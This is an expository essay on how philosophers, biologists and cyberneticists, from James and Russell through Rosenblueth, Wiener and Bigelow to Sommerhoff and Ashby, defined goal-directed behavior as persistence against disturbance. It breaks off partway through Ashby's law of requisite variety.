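# Persistence under Disturbance as a Definition of Purposive Behavior

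## What is the problem of purpose, and what test was proposed for it?

Purposive behavior is behavior directed at an end, such as a salmon swimming upriver to spawn or an emigrant saving money to go home. Biologists and engineers also apply the idea to a body that holds its temperature near 37°C and a missile that turns when its target turns. Philosophers and scientists have argued since the nineteenth century over what, if anything, these cases have in common. One long-standing answer is that a system has a goal if its behavior tends toward one outcome and adjusts to reach or keep that outcome when conditions change or something pushes the system off course. Writers on the subject call such a system goal-directed, and "purposive" here means the same thing. This test is attractive partly because an observer can apply it from outside, without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

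### Why purpose troubled science

When a salmon leaps at a waterfall, the natural explanation is that it is trying to reach the spawning ground. But causes come before their effects, so the salmon's later arrival cannot cause the leap. Some salmon leap just as hard but fall back exhausted and never arrive, so in their case there is no arrival to cause anything.

The British psychologist William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, traced scientists' dislike of explanations by purpose to their quarrel with theologians, who had explained obscure natural processes by the purposes of the Creator. Early physicists supposed that bits of matter strive toward what they desire. Then Newton's mechanics let astronomers predict events from mass, motion and attraction, without referring to anything later than the event, and scientists came to treat this as the pattern for all explanation.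 McDougall thought they went too far when they rejected the purposes of people and animals along with God's, as if explaining that someone went to get a drink because they wanted one were also an appeal to the supernatural.

His own solution was that a person is moved by presently foreseeing the future event, not by the event itself. This is surely right for the emigrant, but the explanation has limited scope. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts the philosopher Ernest Nagel's objection that a tadpole growing into a frog has no belief or desire about frogs, nor any inner state much like one. The biologist Ernst Mayr replaced the intention with an evolved program. Its instructions exist in the DNA before the growth begins, so nothing runs backward in time. Nagel replied that people judge a process to be goal-directed without seeing its program. Okasha finds this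 reply weak, because how people recognize a thing is separate from what makes it that thing. The same distinction applies to any behavioral test of purpose, since passing it might be what having a goal consists in or might only be good evidence of having one.

Another response was to credit living things with a special power, such as the *élan vital*, or vital impulse, of the French philosopher Henri Bergson. William James (1918) had already shown the flaw in this kind of explanation in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, where he criticized the idea that the soul has a faculty of memory. Such a faculty does not explain why people remember yesterday better than last year, or why fever or exhaustion changes what they remember. Anyone who answers that the faculty simply has these oddities by nature has an explanation as complicated as the facts. A life force has the same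 problem, because it does not explain why a newt regrows a lost leg and a mouse does not.

### The fixed end and the varying means

James offered a more useful account in the same chapter, comparing how things behave when their way is blocked. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds some other way to reach her. Similarly, air bubbles that rise under an upturned jar of water stay lodged beneath it, while a frog in the same position explores, swims down again, finds the rim and comes up outside. The filings have only one path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what happens to lie in the way. Romeo can take any number of paths to the same end, which James described as "the fixed end, the varying means".

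With no obstacle in the way, Romeo moves toward Juliet in as straight a line as iron filings move toward a magnet, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. Showing that a behavior benefits the animal is not enough either, because digestion also benefits the animal, and most of James's contemporaries considered digestion automatic. The observer has to change the conditions and see whether the same result still occurs.

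Physiologists were already running this kind of test on frogs. They put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. Then they cut off that foot and applied acid again. If the irritated skin simply triggered a fixed movement of the right leg, the frog should only have moved the stump. Some frogs did only that, but many paused and then wiped the acid away with the left foot. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued from such cases that the first movement had also had a purpose, and that there was therefore intelligence in the spinal cord.

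James adopted their principle but declined to judge their conclusion. He made the pursuit of ends by a choice of means his own criterion of mind, but he also reported that other writers attributed equally well-aimed reflexes to unconscious machinery. The frog's behavior cannot settle that dispute, because it shows that the wiping continues after the usual means is lost, not whether the frog feels or intends anything. Much of the later literature uses the test without inferring a mind from it.

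McDougall's *Psychology* (1912), a short book for general readers, used the same contrast to define behavior itself. A billiard ball stays where a player puts it and, after a push, rolls until it loses its momentum or hits a cushion. A guinea pig placed on a lawn runs back to its hole. If someone pushes it in another direction, it turns back toward the hole as soon as the hand withdraws. If something blocks its path, it tries to get around or over the obstacle, and it keeps trying until it is home or worn out.

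McDougall listed outward signs of purposive behavior. The creature keeps striving when it meets an obstacle and stops once it reaches its goal. While the obstacle remains, it varies the kind and direction of its movements. The whole organism takes part, which excludes the twitch of a single limb. When the situation recurs, the creature usually does a little better. Philosophers' later definitions mostly omit the last two signs, which is reasonable, since a craftsman can act with purpose even after he has stopped improving.

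Many American psychologists of the time preferred to explain behavior without purpose. Gary Cziko (2000), in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, describes how John B. Watson, from 1913, and later B. F. Skinner tried to explain it through stimuli, responses and rewards. They had trouble explaining the fact that James had pointed out. If a reward strengthens one particular movement, such as pressing a lever with the right paw, it is hard to see why the rat should afterwards press the lever with its left paw or its nose. D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, taught rats to swim through a maze to reach food and then raised the floor so that they had to wade, which takes different movements and gives different sensations. After one run the rats did as well as they had swimming, so they had evidently learned where the food was and how to get to it, rather than a series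 of strokes.

The fullest biological version came from the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a reprinted chapter from a book of 1945. Russell gave five rules, which he thought held normally though not without exception:

1. Action ceases when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If the organism has not reached the goal, action usually continues.
3. The action may vary, either by a change of method or by heavier use of one method where another falls short.
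4. The same goal can come about in different ways and from different beginnings, and the end-state is more constant than the route.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

His best example of the first rule concerns blood. A mammal that has bled heavily makes new red cells until their number is normal again, and one that has received extra blood destroys the surplus. If a rabbit is bled and the lost blood is promptly replaced, neither process starts. This is stronger evidence than an activity merely stopping, because it separates bleeding and transfusion from the changes in red cell count they usually cause. The body responds to the state of the blood, and neither the wound nor the transfusion is enough to trigger the response.

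Russell used *Stentor*, a single-celled water animal that lives attached in a tube, as an example of varied effort. When an experimenter directs a stream of fine particles at it, *Stentor* swallows some, then bends away. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beat of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw in water, and throws the particles off. Next it contracts into its tube repeatedly for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally it breaks its attachment and swims off to make a new tube elsewhere. The order can vary, with the reversal sometimes coming before the bending.

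Other cases show an organism reaching its usual end by a route it would never normally take. A newt that loses the lens of its eye grows another from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in an embryo. A dung beetle rolls its ball mainly with its long hind legs. Without them, it uses its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses the middle legs as well, it pushes with the tip of its abdomen and can still bury the ball. But a beetle that loses only its front legs is helpless. Russell gives that failure a single sentence, but it deserves more weight. The beetle can still roll its ball after some injuries but not others, so anyone who calls this behavior goal-directed has to specify the range of injuries for which the description holds.

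Russell wrote that the end somehow helps determine these activities, but he admitted that nobody knew how. He rejected both mechanism and conscious purpose as explanations, and spoke of an element of effort or striving in all living activity. His chapter is hard to improve on as a description, but it explains about as little as the idea of a life force did.

### Plasticity and persistence

Russell's rules mix two properties that philosophers later separated. Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel defined them formally, and Matthew Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) puts both in plain words. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* with respect to the outcome if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range, so that it stays on the way there. A *disturbance*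 is anything inside or outside the system that would prevent or shift the outcome if the system did not compensate. Tugby's falcon has both properties, because it heads for its prey from wherever it starts in a field and changes its flight if the prey moves or something stands in the way.

Plasticity can occur without persistence. Stones that start from different points on a hillside may all end up in the same valley bottom, so the outcome is the same from many beginnings. But a stone that gets stuck behind a log stays there.

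A pair of sparrows that nested one summer in the gutter of Russell's house illustrates the reverse case. Someone cleared the nest away several times, and each time the birds built another in the same place. They persisted in replacing the nest, but as far as Russell reports, they used only one site and one method. Russell's term, "persistency", is looser than Tugby's because it includes continued effort that achieves nothing. The sparrows also meet the stricter definition, because a nest kept reappearing. Such clear cases are uncommon among animals, which usually compensate for a blocked route by taking another.

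### How a system can compensate

None of this explains how a system corrects itself. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow brought one answer from engineering into the debate about purpose. The usual illustration is the household thermostat.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C. This temperature is the *setpoint*, also called the target or reference. The room's temperature is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that the system holds near the setpoint. If someone opens a window in January, the cold air is a disturbance, because without a response the room would settle at a lower temperature. When a sensor reads below 20°C, a switch closes and turns on the heater. When the reading returns to 20°C, the switch opens and the heater turns off. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, because the gap between the present state and the setpoint drives action that shrinks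 the gap. The sensor, switch and heater together form the *regulator*, the part of the system that acts to keep disturbances from changing the controlled variable.

The puzzle about future causes does not arise here. The heater runs because the current reading differs from the current setting, and both exist before the room is warm, even if it never gets warm. A weak heater in a hard frost may run all night without bringing the room to 20°C, so explaining why it runs does not require a warm room in the future.

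The thermostat is also evidence against McDougall's view that purely mechanical processes show nothing analogous to purposive activity, though it is a poor example by his own list, because it has one heater and no second method to try. Okasha reports that Mayr did not accept that feedback is what makes a process goal-directed. Mayr thought it makes a goal-directed process more precise.

A thermostat responds only to temperature, so it turns on the heater whether the room cools because of a cold night or because a guest props the door open. In the biological examples, too, people were among the disturbances from the start. A human hand pushes McDougall's guinea pig off its course, and his nesting bird "resists you with all her feeble powers" if you attack her young. Russell cites a woodpecker in Massachusetts that laid 71 eggs in 73 days in 1883 because someone took one a day and always left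 one behind.

In these reports, the hand and the egg thief are a convenient way to apply a disturbance, and nobody asks what they want. A person can disturb a thermostat by opening a window, but he can also turn down the dial or cut the power, and he may have good reason to. If having a goal means holding to an end against disturbance, is a person who gets in the way just another disturbance?

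## What did Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow say in 1943?

In the engineering work that led to the 1943 paper, the disturbance was an enemy pilot trying to dodge a shell. Bombers in the Second World War flew so fast that a gunner who aimed at a plane's present position would miss, because the shell took up to 20 seconds to arrive. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor, a device that would use a plane's path so far to work out where it would be when the shell arrived. Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that this was not hopeless, because a pilot's ability to dodge is limited. A sudden turn can knock him out or break up the plane, the plane takes time to respond to its controls, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. If he could instead dodge as cleverly as a good poker player plays, few shells would hit him.

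Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor was unsuccessful but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. Human gunners still pointed most of the guns, so he and Bigelow had to describe mathematically how a person guides a movement. Someone who picks up a pencil does not choose which muscles to contract. His nervous system constantly receives information about how far he still is from having the pencil, and each stage of the movement reduces that gap.

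Feedback also fails in a characteristic way. If a ship's steering engine corrects too abruptly, the rudder overshoots, each new correction overshoots further in the opposite direction, and the rudder is soon swinging wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients do this when they reach for something, and he said that some do. The condition, purpose tremor, often accompanies damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Wiener and Bigelow had predicted the symptom from the theory before they knew it existed, which is good evidence that people guide voluntary movements by feedback, though it does not show that having a purpose consists in feedback.

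### The classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study an object only through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it), leaving out how it works inside. They defined behavior as any change in an object relative to its surroundings that someone can detect from outside. This definition covers nearly everything, so they divided behavior up in steps.

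Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first separated active from passive behavior by asking where the energy comes from. An active object supplies the energy for its own output. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it. Only active behavior can be purposeful in this scheme, so, oddly, a hawk descending on a vole can count as purposeful only if it flaps its wings instead of gliding.

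Next they divided active behavior into purposeful and purposeless, or random. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a "definite correlation in time or ..." with another object or event. When a torpedo hits a ship, for example, the two are in the same place at the same time.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted this definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They kept it because they thought purpose was a physiological fact in at least one case, voluntary action. A person who decides to drink picks the purpose of bringing the glass to his mouth, and the movements follow automatically. They thought physiologists had failed to explain voluntary action because stimulating the motor regions of the brain produces movements without triggering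 a purpose. This may be right, but the argument is strange in a paper about inputs and outputs because it starts from what people are aware of choosing.

They used four machines to show where the line falls:

- Engineers design a roulette wheel precisely so that it has no purpose.
- A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition.
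- A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works.
- A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself.

The third step divides purposeful behavior into feedback and non-feedback. In feedback behavior, signals from the goal correct the action while it is under way. Their example of non-feedback behavior is a snake striking at a frog, because the strike is so fast that a nerve impulse probably could not travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. The behavior of a machine that is set to hit a lamp but cannot detect light is also non-feedback.

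The paper then describes purpose tremor. A patient with cerebellar disease shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. His behavior is still purposeful and under feedback, so a system can continually correct its errors and fail because of those corrections.

The last steps concern prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it but shows no sign of anticipating where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of higher order still. The senses also limit prediction. A bloodhound on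 a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only information about distance. The three men guessed, without experiments to support it, that a rat's or a dog's nervous system could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that each step of their classification singles out one interesting feature and lumps everything else together, and that other classifications would be possible. They wanted to show that the same broad classes cover machines and living things. No machine in 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary and no animal rolls on wheels, but they saw these as differences within the classes. They expected to find deep differences only by looking inside, at the metal and electrons of machines and the proteins and ions of living things.

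### A mechanism, but not the test of varied means

James and Russell's criterion for purpose was the ability to reach one end by many routes. The 1943 definition does not include it, though the paper is easy to read as if it did. A torpedo that ran straight through calm water to a stationary ship could satisfy the definition without compensating for anything.

The paper's main contribution is a mechanism that produces such compensation. Wiener described an example, a steering engine in which steam turns the tiller, which moves the rudder, until the tiller's angle matches the position of the wheel. If friction holds the tiller back, the mismatch remains, so the valves let in more steam and the engine pushes harder. The rudder therefore ends up at nearly the same angle under a light or heavy load, without a separate instruction for friction. This mechanism explains persistence through heavier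 use of a single method, but not why *Stentor* gives up one method and tries another.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also used this mechanism to redefine "teleology", the old name for explanation by ends. They thought the word was discredited because people took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect. They dropped that idea and used "teleological" only for purposeful behavior controlled by the object's current error, which made teleology synonymous with control by negative feedback. A teleological system in this sense can be fully deterministic.

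The paper is less clear about whether purpose itself requires feedback. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow write, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," yet the same paragraph introduces purposeful behavior without feedback. The next sentence might reconcile the two, since it requires signals from the goal only "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. But a glimpse beforehand is ordinary input, not control by a continuing error, and the machine that cannot detect light never receives any signal from the lamp. That machine is also hard to tell apart from an aimed gun, which they had just excluded. On the most consistent reading, purposeful behavior is the wider class, teleological behavior is the part of it that works by feedback, and the sentence about all purposeful behavior is a mistake.

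An outside observer can tell the two classes apart only when something interferes with the behavior. The snake can aim at the frog's new position if the frog jumps aside before the strike, but it misses if the frog jumps during the strike. Someone who watched only successful strikes at motionless frogs could not tell whether feedback was involved. Rosenblueth and colleagues settled the question by considering the speed of nerve conduction, which is a fact about the snake's internal workings.

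### Taylor's attack and the reply

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the original paper, contained the philosopher Richard Taylor's attack on that paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the definitions admit far too much. If behavior is any change relative to the surroundings, then a perfectly still object behaves whenever the things around it move. Taylor also noted that the 1943 paper uses the word "correlation" only once and never defines it, so he took it in its ordinary sense of some mutual relation between two things. But anything that comes to rest stands in some relation to something. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian essay on the idea of an internal goal, gives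 the example of a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a definite final position at a definite time, but nobody would say the clock had been aiming at eleven.

Taylor was right about this. Only the words "directed to" exclude the stopped clock, and the definition was supposed to explain what those words mean. Requiring negative feedback would properly exclude the clock, because nothing in the clock returns the hands to eleven if someone moves them. Rózsahegyi reads feedback as the criterion of purpose that Rosenblueth and Wiener intended. But that requirement would also exclude the striking snake, which they count as purposive.

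Taylor's second objection was that the definition depends on the observer. Behavior counts as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and people can interpret the same behavior in many ways. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without quietly bringing in human purposes. Perhaps people say that a torpedo seeks a ship only because they know what navies want torpedoes to do.

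In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener begin by complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything they had written. They had a good answer about the designer's purposes, which they said are irrelevant. They imagined a radar-controlled gun designed to seek enemy planes. When the commanding officer of the post drives past, the gun follows his car and destroys it. The gun was then seeking something other than what its designer intended.

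This answer works because an observer can check it. To find out what a sound-seeking torpedo is seeking, someone could put a noisy buoy beside a silent ship. If the torpedo hits the buoy, it was seeking the source of the noise, whatever the navy or anyone else wanted. The observer still has to choose which possible goals to compare, so the test only partly answers Taylor's complaint.

Rózsahegyi objected that human designers give an automatic device its internal structure, so its goals make sense only as part of human activity. She also granted that the target changes how a homing torpedo runs but not how a hunting rifle fires. That concession seems more important than the objection, because whether a device has a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from.

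Rosenblueth and Wiener went further and claimed that the same analysis covers people. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they described a car following a man with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being or mechanical controls are driving. In *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, Hayles (1999) argues that Wiener's analogies between people and machines avoid questions about what each essentially is. The car example avoids them by including the purpose in the description. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet might follow the same route until the last few meters. Watching for longer or blocking the road would help to distinguish the two cases, but watching a short stretch of driving would not.

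### The goal that does not exist

Taylor's best objection was about goals that do not exist. A man can spend years looking for the fountain of youth, and his search is as purposeful as any. But the fountain does not exist, so he cannot reach a correlation with it or receive signals from it.

One problem is that the 1943 paper uses "goal" in two senses. The definition makes the goal a final condition, but the account of feedback requires signals from the goal during the action, and a condition that does not exist yet cannot send any. According to Rózsahegyi, the philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that the goal must then be an object that exists throughout the action, such as the ship. The examples in the 1950 reply fit this reading, since the torpedo's goal is the source of the sound and the light-seeking device's goal is light. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also allowed for a device that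 avoids light. Both devices could respond to the same lamp, so calling the lamp the goal does not distinguish seeking light from avoiding it. As Rózsahegyi concluded, the goal has to be a relation between the device and the object.

A thermostat avoids the problem by comparing the present temperature with a setting. The man might similarly compare each spring he finds with a description of the fountain. But that description is inside him, and the 1943 method was supposed to leave out what is inside, so Taylor was right on this point.

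Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor offered no account of his own. In his rejoinder he accepted this but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He also pointed out that their idea was not new, because the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed virtually the same thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Taylor proposed that behavior is purposeful when the agent desires something and believes that the behavior will help bring it about. On this account, a search for the fountain of youth can be purposeful, because people can want and believe in things that do not exist.

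It is much less useful for a tadpole, which is the difficulty Nagel raised for any explanation by intention. Taylor used the word "belief" very broadly. He would say that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if the man had never thought about the chair, and Taylor treated desire the same way. If beliefs can be that tacit, it is hard to see why a torpedo could not believe that the ship is where the noise is, and Taylor would have to say what else the torpedo lacks.

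The 1943 paper also doesn't specify how much disturbance a torpedo must overcome to count as purposive. A torpedo might follow a ship through a gentle turn but lose it in a sharp one. It corrects its errors over a limited range, and the paper gives no way to state that range.

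## How did Sommerhoff and Ashby make the idea exact?

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff found a way to state that range in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He wanted to say what it means for a response to suit its circumstances without mentioning anyone's intentions. His answer depends on what would have happened under other conditions, and he named the relation *directive correlation*. It connects four things:

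- The *coenetic variable* is an earlier condition that influences both the response and the surroundings. Sommerhoff formed "coenetic" from the Greek for "common".
- The *response* is what the system does next.
- The *environmental circumstance* is the state of the surroundings at the moment of the response.
- The *focal condition* is the outcome that the response and the circumstance then produce together.

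If an anti-aircraft gun's shells take 20 seconds to reach a plane flying straight at 100 meters per second, the gun has to aim 2,000 meters ahead of the plane. The coenetic variable is the plane's speed, which the gun's radar measures. This speed determines the gun's aim, which is the response. If the pilot holds his course, it also determines how the plane is moving when the gun fires, which is the circumstance. The focal condition is that the shell hits the plane.

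A single hit does not show directive correlation. A gun bolted in place to aim 2,000 meters ahead would also have hit this plane. The two guns' aim would have differed if the plane had flown at another speed. At 120 meters per second, the plane would have covered 2,400 meters, and the radar-guided gun would have aimed that far ahead, while the bolted gun would have missed.

Sommerhoff's condition generalizes this. Let c be a value of the coenetic variable, r(c) the response that follows from it, and e(c) the circumstance that follows from it. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, with respect to some outcome, if there is a set of possible values of c that meets three requirements:

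1. Both r(c) and e(c) change when c changes.
2. Every matching pair, r(c) with e(c), leads to the outcome.
3. Mismatched pairs, such as an aim of 2,400 meters and a speed of 100 meters per second, do not.

The third requirement excludes cases in which the response makes no difference. If a shell burst destroyed everything in the sky, the gun would destroy the plane wherever it was aimed.

This condition handles several cases that were difficult for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The stopped clock doesn't meet it, because nothing would have brought the hands to eleven if they had started somewhere else. The striking snake meets it without feedback, as long as the frog sits still, because the frog's position a moment earlier determines both where the frog is and where the snake aims. But the man who looks for the fountain of youth still doesn't meet it, because no pairing of response and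 circumstance produces the outcome.

The set of values is the important addition because it specifies how much variation the system can cope with. It also makes directedness a matter of degree. A gun that hits planes at any speed from 50 to 200 meters per second is more directed than one that works only between 80 and 120, because the first range contains the second. A third gun might work only between 90 and 110 meters per second but also hit climbing planes. To rank it against the other two, someone has to decide how much a climb is worth in meters per second, and the definition gives no rule for doing so.

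A system can also be highly directed with respect to one variable and not at all with respect to another. The gun is directed toward hitting planes over a range of speeds, but if a saboteur cuts the cable from the radar, the gun's aim does not change to make up for the missing signal.

### Where the right responses come from

Engineers built the gun's aiming rule into it in advance, but animals often have to learn their rules for how to act. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or stalk it. Later it learns to sit close enough to be warmed but not burned. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a purely mechanical nervous system could improve in this way. He built a machine called the homeostat to test his answer and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

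The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the center, and this current pulls their magnets to one side or the other. Each connection has a control for the current's direction and another for its strength. With some settings, the four magnets come to rest at the center and return there after a push. Under other settings, every movement causes a larger one, and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

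An operator could make these adjustments by hand, but Ashby also let stepping switches make them. Each of the four units has a switch with 25 positions, giving 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the electrical values from a published table of random numbers rather than choosing values that would work. When a magnet swings about 45° from the center, a relay closes and that unit's switch starts stepping through its positions. The switch stops when the magnet comes back within the limit, so the machine keeps the first combination it reaches that holds every magnet within the limit.

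Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. A thermostat is stable in the ordinary sense, because it corrects the temperature by one fixed rule. An ultrastable system also changes the rule when the rule stops working. Ashby applied the idea to animals using what he called *essential variables*, quantities such as blood volume that must stay within limits for the animal to live. In the homeostat, the angles of the magnets serve as the essential variables.

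In the simplest trial, a single unit fed its current back into itself. When the operator pushed the magnet aside, it returned to the center. He then reversed the connection, so that the current drove the magnet away from the center. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved one position, and the new value happened to make the unit stable again. After a second reversal, the first three positions failed and the fourth worked. After each recovery, the operator pushed the magnet again to check that it came back.

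The next trial used two units. The operator controlled the connection from the first to the second, and a stepping switch controlled the connection from the second to the first. Before the operator reversed his connection, an upward movement on the second unit's trace produced an upward movement on the first unit's. After he reversed it and the machine settled again, an upward movement on the second unit's trace produced a downward movement on the first unit's, because the switch had reversed the other connection. The two reversals canceled out. When the operator reversed his connection again, the machine became stable after the switch had changed three times.

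Ashby also tested the machine with complications that nobody had thought of when he built it. With three units running stably, he tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fiber, so they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a combination that made it stable with the fiber in place. Removing the fiber made the system unstable again, because the new switch settings depended on it.

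This is the best evidence in the book that a machine can adapt to a change its designer did not foresee. It also supplies what the 1943 account of feedback lacked, a way to give up a failing method and try another. Ashby's first biological example was *Stentor*, the same animal that Russell had used. Both *Stentor* and the homeostat stop changing when one way of behaving succeeds. But *Stentor* usually tries its remedies in a sensible order, starting with the mildest and leaving its tube only as a last resort, while the order of the homeostat's settings came from a table of random numbers.

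In each of these trials, a person was interfering with the machine, but nothing in its circuits represents what that person wants. When the operator reversed a connection, this affected the magnets just as if a technician had wired it wrongly, and the switches compensated in the same way. If he had tied the magnets together because he preferred them that way, the switches would have moved just as they did. But he could have turned the machine off whenever he liked, because no position of the switches restores the power. The wiring alone determines which kinds of tampering the homeostat counteracts.

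Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary autopilot connected backward to the ailerons responds to a slight roll by increasing it until the plane crashes. The homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but the deviation would set its switches moving, and it would level the plane once they reached a suitable setting. The logic of the comparison is fair, but the homeostat changes its settings only after something has gone badly wrong, and an aircraft may not survive several bad settings in a row.

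The search can also take far too long. If half of all settings are stable, the machine needs about two tries on average. But if a system has 100 variables, each with an even chance of being right, and all of them must be right at once, it needs about 2¹⁰⁰ tries, which is more than 10³⁰. Ashby acknowledged that ultrastability alone is not enough for large systems in which every part constantly affects every other. In later chapters he discussed systems whose parts can stay inactive for a while, so that one part can adapt without upsetting the rest.

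Ashby's general claims went beyond what his machine, the homeostat, showed. In the second edition of *Design for a Brain* (1960), he concluded that any isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves toward states of equilibrium, and that these states are exceptionally resistant to disturbance. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, which is generally admiring, gives the counterexample of some chaotic systems that lose no energy, move through nearly all the states open to them and never settle. The homeostat therefore returns to the center because of how Ashby built it, and he could not assume that every mechanism would do the same.

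### A game against the disturbances

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby left out the machinery and asked what all regulators have in common. He described a game in which player D chooses a row of a table, and player R sees the row and then chooses a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
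|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | **a** | c |
| 2 | **a** | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | **a** |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Matching his moves to D's in this way keeps the outcome constant. If he always played α, the outcome would be *b*, *a* or *c*, depending on D's move. D's moves stand for disturbances, R's moves for the regulator's responses, and the table for the facts about the world that determine the result of each combination.

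R could also hold the outcome at *b* by answering 1, 2 and 3 with α, γ and β, or at *c* with γ, β and α. (Ashby later added a separate controller to set R's target outcome.) In other tables, R has less choice. Ashby's next example has five rows and four columns. R can always produce *a* because every row contains one, but it can't produce *b* after one of D's moves, and it can never produce *c* because the table has none.

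Ashby measured a regulator by how little an observer can learn about the disturbances from the outcome. If someone in an air-conditioned room can tell from its temperature that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is poor. With a perfect one and the blinds drawn, he would learn nothing about the weather. The measure is appealing because it applies to a fencer as well as to a machine. The fencer watches his opponent closely and moves constantly, but if he parries every thrust, his blood volume afterward is much the same as if there had been no duel.

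### The law of requisite variety

The fencer needs a different parry for each kind of thrust, and Ashby worked out how many responses a regulator must have. He began with tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so the regulator cannot get the same result against two different disturbances by repeating one move.

Suppose such a table has nine rows and three columns. Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so it appears at most three times in the whole table. R has to pick one entry from each row, so his picks must include at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes. With only one column, he would get nine different outcomes. He needs at least nine columns to get the same outcome whatever D does.

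The same argument works for any number of rows and columns:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby used the word *variety* for the number of different possibilities, and he usually measured it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

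This is the *law of requisite variety*, which Ashby summed up as "variety can destroy variety". With eight disturbances and two responses, for example, V_D is 3 bits and V_R is 1 bit, because 8 is 2³ and 2 is 2¹. V_O is then at least 2 bits, so there are at least four outcomes. R can lower this limit only by having more responses.

The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, which a regulator may not be able to reach. In Ashby's nine-by-three table, the regulator R can get the outcome *k* in each of the first three rows, but the other rows have fewer outcomes in common. The fewest outcomes R can get over all nine rows is five, although the law would allow three. A regulator therefore needs the right responses as well as enough of them.

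A regulator needs fewer responses if the same response works against several disturbances. Ashby set his readers a problem about a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr. A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs. B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr. C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains only whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks are enough to please whichever guest comes, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B.

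To allow for such cases, suppose that each outcome can appear up to k times in a column. It can then cover k times as many rows, and the law becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − log k

With twelve disturbances, three responses and k = 2, there must be at least 12 ÷ (3 × 2) = 2 outcomes. A tortoise relies mostly on a large k. Its shell turns many different bites and blows into the same slight pressure on the tissues underneath, so the tortoise hardly has to respond. The fencer, who wears no armor, has to rely on the variety of his responses.

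Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that keep coming, using the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, *entropy*. Write H(D) for the uncertainty about the disturbance, H(R) for that about the response and H(E) for that about the outcome. A subscript marks what an observer already knows, so H_D(R) is the uncertainty left about the response once he knows the disturbance. In place of the rule against repeated outcomes, Ashby assumed that when the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H_R(E) ≥ H_R(D). The proof then takes three steps:

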